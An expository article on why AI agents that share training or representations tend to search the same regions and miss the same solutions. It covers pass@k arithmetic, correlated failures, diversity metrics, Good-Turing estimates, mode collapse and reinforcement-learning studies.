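# How shared training and shared representations make AI agents' searches miss the same regions

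## How a learned prior decides what a search tries

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works towards a goal in steps. It proposes an action, a piece of code or an idea, observes what happens, and proposes again. Much of this work is search, because nobody knows beforehand which molecule will bind or which line of a program causes a fault. The agent can try only a small fraction of the possible candidates, and its training largely determines which ones it tries. Agents that share their training tend to look in the same places, so even a large number of them can miss a solution that lies elsewhere. This matters because developers now run many agents, often copies of one model, in the hope that more agents will look in more places.

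A family looking for a lost car key faces the same problem on a small scale. The search space is all the candidates somebody could try, which here means every spot in and around the house. A region is a group of candidates that rest on one underlying approach, such as "it is still in a coat", so five coats are five candidates but one region. The prior is what experience makes a person likely to try before the search has given any feedback. This family has always found the key in a coat or on the kitchen table, so they are likely to try those places. Once the search is under way, a person's chance of trying a given spot next also depends on what they have already seen and what the others have said. The proposal distribution is the set of these chances across all the spots. If the key has fallen into the recycling bin this time, four people with the same habits may all search the coats without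 anyone checking the bin.

In a language model, the prior comes from training. Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, studied a model that does symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of measurements. Here the search space is every expression the software can evaluate, and a region might be all the formulas with one structure, such as a sum of two exponentials. The model receives one formula and proposes the next. Song recorded 34,651 such steps over ten runs, but after rare steps were removed, only 3,349 distinct pairs of formulas remained. The model's prior does not account for all of this repetition, because removing rare steps lowers the count and the surrounding software also discarded formulas that scored badly. In a simpler test, Song had several language models pick the next square on the way to a target on a five-by-five board, with steps allowed in four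 directions. In the case Song shows, every step the models settled on led closer to the target. This works on an open board, but if a wall made it necessary to move away from the target first, a model that only moved closer would never try the only route.

How often an agent proposes a candidate does not depend on whether the candidate is correct. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical model of systems that generate candidates, check them and retrain on the ones they accept, therefore keeps the set of valid candidates separate from the distribution that the system samples.

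### The chance of reaching a region

Suppose that an agent's proposal distribution gives a region the probability p. One proposal misses the region with probability 1 − p, and k independent proposals all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Setting this probability to one half gives the number of proposals needed for an even chance, which is about 0.693/p for small p. At p = 0.00001, that is about 69,300 proposals. The formula doesn't depend on the number of agents, so splitting the work among a hundred identical agents, at 693 proposals each, saves time but doesn't reduce the total. An agent with a different prior, under which the same region has p = 0.05, needs only 14 proposals. In this example, changing the prior helps as much as making roughly 5,000 times as many proposals.

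The calculation assumes p stays fixed. Feedback from the task can raise p if a near miss points the agent in the right direction, or lower it if early results make some other region look promising.

For tasks where a program can mark each answer right or wrong, researchers report this quantity as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, defines it as the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems in a test set. Since nobody knows p, the usual method is to draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones and compute

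1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the share of all possible batches of k, taken from the n answers, that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 256, pass@16 comes to about 12%.

A model can fail every sampled attempt at a problem and still have a nonzero probability p of solving it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems on which a model had produced no correct answer in 128 attempts, then drew fresh batches of 128. The fresh batches produced correct answers to about 19.5% of these problems. This is unsurprising because, by the formula, a problem with p = 0.005 has a 53% chance of yielding no correct answers in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of yielding at least one in the next 128.

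### Three ways to miss a region

An agent may give the right region almost no probability. If each proposal has a 0.00001 probability of landing there, 1,000 proposals give about a 1% chance of a hit. Saying that a language model "could" produce a given idea means little, because these models assign some probability to nearly any text. Avestimehr and colleagues use the term effective support for the candidates that a system can generate with non-negligible probability within its computing budget. They also prove that if retraining never expands the effective support, the system will only ever find valid candidates that were in it at the start. A better checker does not help in this situation. The proposal distribution has to change, for instance through a different model or a suggestion from a person.

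A search can also miss a region because other proposals are more likely. If an agent acts only on its most likely proposal and gives one approach 40% and another 35%, it tries the 40% approach every time, and so do a hundred copies of it. Retraining can create the same situation gradually. In the model of Avestimehr and colleagues, a candidate the system has already accepted scores higher in each round than one it hasn't found. The undiscovered candidate's probability relative to the accepted one's falls by at least a factor of e^(ηΔ) per round, where Δ is the score advantage and η the strength of the retraining. If ηΔ is 0.5, ten rounds make the undiscovered candidate at least about 150 times less likely relative to the accepted one. This decline is fast enough that the system may never find the candidate, even with unlimited rounds, although it could have found it at the start. Tying each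 update to a fixed base distribution prevents this by keeping every candidate within a constant factor of its base probability, but it doesn't add candidates that the base distribution lacks. Avestimehr and colleagues present this as a simplified model of how accepted outputs affect later ones, not as a description of how a neural network's weights change.

Finally, an agent can try the right region and wrongly discard it. If a checker accepts a correct candidate only with probability r, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^k. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the agent needs 69 proposals instead of 14 for an even chance of success. Where no checker exists, many systems draw several answers and return the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this rule can get worse as the number of samples grows. For example, if a model answers a two-choice question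 correctly 40% of the time, the right answer appears at least once among 5 samples in 92% of cases but wins the vote in 32%. With 25 samples, it is almost certain to appear but wins in only 15% of cases.

### Why agents with the same weak spots miss together

Agents that work separately do not necessarily fail independently, so their chances of failure cannot simply be multiplied. If each of five agents misses half the time, multiplying predicts that all five will miss together about 3% of the time. Aerospace engineers once made the same calculation for N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to one specification and the finished programs vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the calculation is too optimistic in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

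Their central quantity is θ(x), the share of all the programmers who might take the job whose program would fail on input x. Transferred to search, θ is the probability that a single agent, given a particular task, fails to try the region that holds the solution. For an agent that draws k proposals, θ is (1 − p)^k, and it varies from task to task because p does. Now fix one task. The agents work separately, so n of them all miss with probability θ^n. Over many tasks, the rate of joint misses, in which every agent fails to try the region, is the mean of θ^n. Anyone who knows only the average miss rate and assumes independence will instead compute the nth power of the mean of θ. Because θ^n curves upwards for n of 2 or more, the mean of its values can never lie below its value at the mean (a result known as Jensen's inequality), and therefore

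mean of θ^n ≥ (mean of θ)^n

For two agents, the gap equals the variance of θ, so it is zero only if θ is the same on practically every task. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins show tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

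The gap grows quickly when some tasks are much harder for these agents than others. Let θ be 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, for an average of 0.5:

| Agents | Rate of joint misses | Rate if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 25% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 0.0001% |

It takes 38 agents to bring joint misses below 1%, compared with 7 if their misses were independent. This happens even when the agents don't communicate or copy one another.

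A low failure rate does not protect against the effect either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the voting system needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. It would need only 5 if the versions failed independently. They chose the distribution of θ in this calculation as a plausible illustration, since no measurements existed. They also found that adding versions makes a majority vote worse on inputs where more than half of the programs fail. Bay and Yearick describe the same pattern for language models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper that extends the model, adds that debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them.

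The inequality applies only to averages over agents drawn at random from one population. This limit matters for design because two particular agents can have complementary weak spots, and then they both miss less often than independence predicts. If one agent misses with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the others, and its partner has the opposite rates, they both miss 9% of the time on every task. Independence would predict 25%, and two agents with the same weak spots would both miss 41% of the time on average.

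Researchers usually find more joint failures than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson found this in programs written by people, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among programs written by AI agents, where independence predicts about 115. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a language model had to judge the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. A statistical model based only on how hard each teammate was to judge and how accurate each language model was already predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as independence, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee derived. Some language models made even more joint errors than the statistical model predicted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made 1.66 times as many, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no further excess. Mixing different models removed the further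 excess but not the part due to shared difficulty, so a mixed team is probably only a partial remedy.

The same inequality applies to a single model on a whole test set. Bay and Yearick point out that 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the average success rate, is an upper bound on the share of problems that n samples will solve. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten samples leave one problem in 11 unsolved. If every problem had the average rate of one half, they would leave only one in 1,024. Problems with a success rate of zero remain unsolved at any n.

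### Diversity and coverage

Researchers rarely know the probability of each region, so they measure the search's output instead. Diversity is how much the candidates produced differ from one another, and coverage is the share of relevant regions that the search has tried at least once. The two are easy to confuse because most common measures capture only diversity.

The simplest measure counts distinct forms. This takes little computation, but the result depends on what counts as distinct. Song merged formulas only when their text was identical, so x + 1 and 1 + x would count as two. A count also ignores how evenly the candidates are spread, which Shannon entropy takes into account. The entropy is the sum of −q log₂ q over the categories, where q is the fraction of candidates in each category. A hundred proposals spread equally over four approaches have an entropy of 2 bits. If 97 of them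 take one approach and each of the others gets a single proposal, the count is still four, but the entropy drops to 0.24 bits.

Calculating entropy requires categories, which free text lacks. A common solution is to have a model turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Diversity is then measured as the average distance between pairs of embeddings. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, object that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity rises. If items are identical within groups and unrelated across them, the average is 0.5 for two equally large groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of groups raises the average by less.

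Their alternative, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n items, in which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ gives n non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and show how the set's variation is distributed over separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

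Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 for unrelated items (eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5), 1.75 at s = 0.5, 1.22 at s = 0.9, and 1 for identical items (eigenvalues 1 and 0). A set with 90 copies of one item and 10 of an unrelated one scores 1.38. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the work in the general calculation grows with the cube of the number of items, which makes it slow for large sets.

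The Vendi score matches human judgement of diversity fairly well. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score matched their choice in 87% of comparisons, and the average distance between embeddings matched it in 81%. However, the experts judged only the proposals they were shown, not what was missing from the sets.

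A more diverse set of proposals can cover fewer regions. Suppose there are twenty approaches to making a slow program faster, and each counts as one region. One agent makes ten proposals, all of which store earlier results for reuse. They concern different parts of the program and use different vocabulary, so the similarity between any two is only 0.2. Their Vendi score is 8.8 out of a possible 10, but they cover one region. A second agent makes four proposals in nearly the same words, with a similarity of 0.6, each for a different approach. Their score is 2.6, but they cover four regions. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that their score describes a set by itself, without a reference to compare it with. Measuring coverage requires a list of the regions that matter, and nobody has a complete one for open-ended problems.

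### Estimating what a sampler has not yet drawn

Without such a list, we can still estimate how much is missing by looking only at the output. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives a method for this, much of which Good credited to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches N animals and n₁ species appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately n₁/N. Similarly, if 1,000 proposals include 30 kinds that occur only once, about 3% of further proposals should be of a new kind.

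A species with probability p is absent from N draws with probability (1 − p)^N, so the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen species, has an expected value equal to the sum of p(1 − p)^N. The expected number of species seen exactly once is the sum of Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1), which almost equals the expected missing mass. The estimate requires no assumption about how common each species is, and the guarantees quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) imply that its error shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

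The missing mass, however, weights each unseen region by the sampler's own probability of proposing it, so a region the sampler would never propose adds nothing. Suppose the agent that always suggested storing earlier results instead gave the other nineteen approaches a combined probability of 0.0001. About nine times in ten, 1,000 proposals would include none of them. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass would then be zero, because no approach would occur exactly once. That is close to the true 0.01% chance that the agent's next proposal is a new approach, but 95% of the regions would remain untried, and the sample would contain no evidence of them.

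A high estimate can also mislead, because the new kinds it predicts may be worthless or may repeat finds from an earlier round. For these reasons, Avestimehr and colleagues accept Good-Turing only as a check on repetition within one batch of proposals, not as a measure of how many valid discoveries remain.

Related methods estimate the number of unseen kinds rather than their probability, but they have the same limit. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) searched for short instructions that improve a model's performance on a task. They estimated how many they had not yet found using capture-recapture, a technique from wildlife surveys. If f₁ instructions have turned up once and f₂ twice, the estimated number still unseen is f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), so 12 instructions found once and 6 found twice suggest about nine more. They treat this as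 a lower bound that applies only to what their own sampling process could still draw. Their candidates came from three sources: web searches, a language model's direct suggestions and the records of an earlier optimisation program. A region that appears in one source but never in another is direct evidence of a gap, and a single agent's output cannot provide that evidence, however large it is.

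## One model sampled many times, before and after further training

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. The numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6 allow five kinds of solution, including (4 + 2) × (6 − 2), (6 + 4 + 2) × 2 and (4 − 2) × 6 × 2. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, collected 16 answers to this puzzle from Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. All 16 were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2, which is correct, but the search missed the other four kinds of solution.

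These answers came from a method that Fang and colleagues built to make a model's solutions more varied, not from ordinary repeated sampling. The method starts 16 lines of reasoning and extends each by one step in four ways, which gives 64 partial solutions. It adds a phrase such as "The final answer is" to each, so that the model has to give an answer early. It then keeps 16 of the 64, favouring those whose early answer the model gives with confidence and whose internal representation of that answer differs from the representations of those already kept. After at most 15 such rounds, the model completes the 16 that remain.

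This procedure can only select among continuations that the model proposes. If all 64 lead to 6 × 4 + 2 − 2, Fang and colleagues report that no weight on diversity helps, because there is nothing different to keep. They saw the same pattern in other puzzles with a repeated number, where the two equal numbers cancel out. For 2, 6, 6 and 12, for example, the model settled on 12 × 2 + 6 − 6. A puzzle without a repeated number, 2, 6, 10 and 12, has nine kinds of solution, and the 16 answers covered three of them.

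Fang and colleagues picked these puzzles out as failures, and the method did better elsewhere. Over 204 puzzles, each with at least four kinds of solution, it raised Qwen3-8B's average coverage from 62% to 69% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B showed the same rise in coverage. Making the sampling more random was not a reliable substitute. However, the method uses more computation than ordinary sampling. When Fang and colleagues gave ordinary sampling the same budget, enough for 29 answers per puzzle, Qwen3-8B's coverage reached 68%. Drawing 13 more answers would therefore have produced about four-fifths of the gain. The method still has an advantage when answers are slow or costly to test, since it leaves only 16 to check.

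Researchers can list every kind of solution in this game, so they can measure coverage directly and check diversity measures against it. Embeddings of full responses tracked coverage poorly. Two responses to the same puzzle had an average similarity of 0.95, because the model reasons in much the same words whatever solution it reaches. Fang and colleagues tested whether embedding similarity could separate pairs of responses with the same kind of solution from pairs with different kinds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, embeddings of full responses scored 0.57 and embeddings of the final expression alone scored 0.95. A search that discards duplicates using full-response embeddings would therefore often discard the wrong candidates.

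It is unclear which part of Qwen3-8B's training made one answer so dominant. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces the base model. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks that a program can mark. Both kinds of further training can narrow the proposal distribution.

### How preference training sharpens a prior

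In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they chose. People tend to prefer familiar text, which is called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who also devised the sampling method described below. Even when two answers are equally correct, people tend to favour the one a base model is more likely to produce.

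A short derivation shows what this preference does to the trained model. Suppose that training gives an answer y the score

r(y) = q(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's quality, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, which is the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. A standard form of preference training seeks the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best distribution is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Putting the score into this expression turns the logarithm back into a probability and gives

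π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

The trained distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power, multiplied by a term for quality. The power is 1 if there is no typicality bias, so answers of equal quality keep their original proportions. Any typicality bias raises the power above 1, and a weaker penalty then raises it further.

When α equals β, the power is 2. If three equally good approaches have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, squaring these gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. It now takes 32 samples instead of 7 to have an even chance of seeing the least likely approach, even though it is as good as the others. Approaches that start out rarer lose much more. If one is 1,000 times less likely than another of equal quality, squaring makes it a million times less likely.

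Collecting more comparisons would not solve this problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward can match annotators' preferences perfectly and still contain their bias. A developer would have to change whom or what the training rewards. But the derivation describes an ideal end point and assumes the bias is proportional to the logarithm of the probability. Real training may stop well short of that point, so the formula explains the direction of the change better than its size.

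*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such training data, also describes probability becoming concentrated on a narrow set of preferred answers. This is usually called mode collapse, after the mode, or most likely value, of a distribution. Further training does not always cause it, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, has no built-in tendency towards it. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models' answers were more varied than the target data and others were less varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could bring both closer to the target.

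### Asking for several answers in one response

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A program then picks one at random, weighted by the probabilities the model wrote.

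Asking for several answers in a single list helps because the model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes the next one, and repeating an answer would be a poor continuation. With the sharpened distribution of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, three separate requests all return the most likely approach 48% of the time, whereas a list of three answers without repetition would contain all three approaches. The stated probabilities are less dependable, because the model generates them as text too, and they need not match how often it would give each answer when asked separately.

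In a direct comparison, the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question, on simple questions with many valid answers. A single answer covered about 6% of them on average. These are the shares that the first 100 answers covered:

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
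| All answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The results suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. But both models are several generations old, so newer ones may respond differently, and the questions had answers that are easy to recall. If a model gives an approach almost no probability even after it has listed the obvious ones, a longer list is unlikely to include it.

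Developers can also act earlier, when they prepare the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes one method that keeps good but rare answers, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety produces random and unhelpful responses, so developers cannot simply maximise it.

### Why rewards miss what a model never samples

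In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics, and runs a set of tests for code. Because a program does the checking, people's preference for the familiar doesn't directly affect which attempts are rewarded.

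Training can reward a correct approach only after the model samples it. Suppose a correct approach has a probability of 0.0001 and training draws 64 attempts each time it visits the problem. The hit formula gives the approach a 0.6% chance of appearing in a visit, so it takes about 157 visits on average to reward it once. Another correct approach with a probability of 0.3 appears about 19 times in the first visit. Training then makes that approach more common, which can leave even less probability for the rare one. The rare approach may be equally good, or better on other problems, but the reward can't reflect this until the model samples it.

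If every attempt at a problem fails, the model may learn nothing from them. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, rates each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. When all 64 fail and receive the same score, none counts as better than average, so the model gets no information about how to improve.

Reinforcement learning can still make an unsampled approach more likely. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewards on one problem change its proposals on others. Training on easier problems might teach a technique that a harder one needs and raise the probability of solving the harder one from 0.0001 to 0.01. With 64 attempts per visit to the harder problem, 47% of visits would then include at least one success, which training can then reinforce. The disagreement about RLVR is largely about how often this happens.

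### Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows a model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of the same models after RLVR, drawing many answers to each problem and measuring pass@k. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong results on a hard competition test scored nearly 30% higher than their base models at small k, but they also fell behind as k grew.

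Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 problems with a probability of 0.4 per attempt and the other 30 with a probability of 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 29% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 63%. The base model is ahead from six attempts on, and with 128 attempts it solves about 98%, compared with 70% for the trained model. Yue and colleagues observed a similar pattern during training, when the score for one attempt rose and the score for 256 attempts fell.

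Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved, because a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess some final answers by luck. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they found valid reasoning in five of the base model's six unambiguous cases. These samples are small, but luck does not seem to explain most of the result. They also found the same pattern in code generation, where tests are hard to pass by guessing.

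They concluded that RLVR mostly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions that its base model could already produce. Even this improvement was incomplete. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and with each one the trained model scored far lower in one attempt than the base model did in 256. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems that a model could solve, presumably because the stronger model supplies solutions that the student would not have sampled.

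The evidence supports a narrower claim than "reinforcement learning cannot teach anything new". Pass@k records whether a model solved a problem but not how, so a trained model could learn a new approach to a problem it could already solve and its score would not change. A solution that does not appear in 128 or 256 attempts can still have a nonzero probability, as the fresh batches in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* showed, so it is difficult to prove that training created or destroyed an ability. The trained model is also the better choice for a user who can check only one answer, even if it solves fewer problems than the original model at large k.

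In *ProRL*, by contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The dispute continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* turned the question in Yue and colleagues' title into a positive claim and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* stressed the opposite effect. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard, so it could raise the chance of success on a hard problem before training reaches it, which is the way around the sampling limit described above.

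These findings can be compatible because they concern different training procedures. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and named longer training and interaction with an environment as possible ways forward. Narrowing is more likely if a model mostly practises on problems it already sometimes solves. Widening requires either that success elsewhere makes the missing approach more probable or that an outside source supplies it.

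### Repeated attempts at open mathematical problems

These experiments used small models and problems with known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test, with 68 conjectures drawn from the hundreds of unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

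Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Counting all attempts, it solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, on first inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

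The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The rise from two to five reflects more than repeated sampling. Astra had already solved problem 1 in the original run, but the solution did not count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The solution to problem 571 cost $617, more than any failed attempt in the original run. Problem 548 is the clearest case for trying again. A later attempt solved it for $363, less than the $545 to $572 that the failed attempts in the original run had actually cost because of a pricing error. Either chance or the changed setup made the difference.

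Astra's successes were also concentrated on a few problems. On the 61 problems in the table, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every problem had the same 7% chance per attempt, three attempts each would solve about 12 of them, but Astra solved five. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programs that fail on the same inputs. An earlier database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a similar clustering, with success rates of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026).

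The 172 failures put a rough limit on what a few more attempts could achieve. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the average chance was probably below 1.7%. Even at 1.7%, it would take about 40 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving a particular problem. Some of the 56 problems may have been much more likely to be solved than others, but two to five attempts each are too few to identify them.

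Astra may have found a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean within the budget, so its failures don't show that it never tried the right approach. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result missing from the Lean library.

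Astra's successful attempts at a problem did not always use the same argument. Its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that this is a first impression and that mathematicians may disagree about which proofs are essentially the same. Still, the proofs varied much more than the 16 identical puzzle answers, which counts against the idea that repeated runs of one model always end up in one region. A long attempt involves many choices and much feedback from the proof checker, so separate runs have more opportunities to diverge.

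Other solvers soon reached problems that Astra had missed. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including Astra's five, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had completed at least two attempts on 56 of the 63 problems it had not solved, so it had failed repeatedly on at least five of the 12 newly solved problems.

Many of the new solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems from across mathematics and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* cited an OpenAI statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as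 much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If these accounts are accurate, changing the model achieved more on these problems than several further attempts with Astra. But the new model may simply be better at mathematics, so its success does not isolate the effect of a different prior.

The release also gives no reliable success rate. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and withheld the prompts. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, considers claims about single-prompt solutions unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

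A model can sometimes reach a result long before anyone asks for it. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Users then got two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of the same results in an ordinary chat, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That result was the existence of nonsofic groups, a question in abstract algebra. The users already knew that a proof existed, which may have made the search easier, but the older models needed no new training to find one.

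## Agents that repeat learned moves in houses, puzzles and web searches

An agent that acts in an environment gets feedback after every step, so it can change course when its usual approach fails, for example by looking elsewhere when a drawer is empty. In three experiments, set in simulated homes, escape-room puzzles and web search, agents often repeated the same moves despite this feedback. Only the household experiment compares the agents' moves with the examples they learned from, and even there, training is not the only possible explanation. The other two don't trace the repetition to training.

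### Household searches that follow old routes

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a home, in which an agent might have to find a mug and put it on a shelf. The agent reads a description of the room and types commands such as "go to cabinet 3", but it has to open a closed cabinet to see what is inside. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on an expert's example routes through simulated homes of this kind, then tested it in similar rooms where the objects were in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited places in the same order as in a training route.

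A search counted as a replay if it covered as little as a third of the training route, and any cabinet counted as equivalent to any other. More than half of the failed searches were replays, but so were most of the searches overall, so this share does not show that replays failed more often than new routes.

The overlap suggests that fine-tuning shaped the search. However, the expert's routes were also sensible, so a model looking for a mug might check the countertop and then the cabinets without having seen an example. A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of one model on routes with different orders and check whether each copy searches in the order it was trained on.

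A model without this fine-tuning was also repetitive. Bae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, search a series of homes with different layouts and targets. It produced about 21 distinct routes per 100 searches, and its actions had an entropy of 1.94. The belief-guided method described below raised these figures to 50 routes and 3.11. If the entropies are in bits, the increase is equivalent to going from about four equally common actions to about nine. The expert's routes cannot explain the untuned model's repetition, but the model's general training might.

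In belief-guided search, the agent keeps an explicit estimate of where the object might be. At the start, a language model writes a few guesses about the household, such as "cabinets contain cups", and the method turns these into a probability for each place. The model then predicts what the agent would see in the most promising unexplored places. The agent goes where looking should reduce its uncertainty most, then updates its guesses and probabilities from what it sees. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

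Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, is the entropy of the current probabilities minus the average entropy after looking. Suppose a mug is in one of four places, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and looking in a place always settles whether the mug is there. Checking the first place has an information gain of 0.88 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for any of the others. If the first place is empty, the probability for each of the other three rises to one third, so the agent has a clear reason to move on.

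On ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model completed 79.3% of tasks when the objects were where they had been in training and 71.6% when they had moved. Belief-guided search raised these figures to 87.5% and 85.3%, so the drop caused by moving the objects shrank from 7.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The smaller drop is better evidence than the rise in entropy that the agent adapted to each home, because an agent could vary its route without searching any better.

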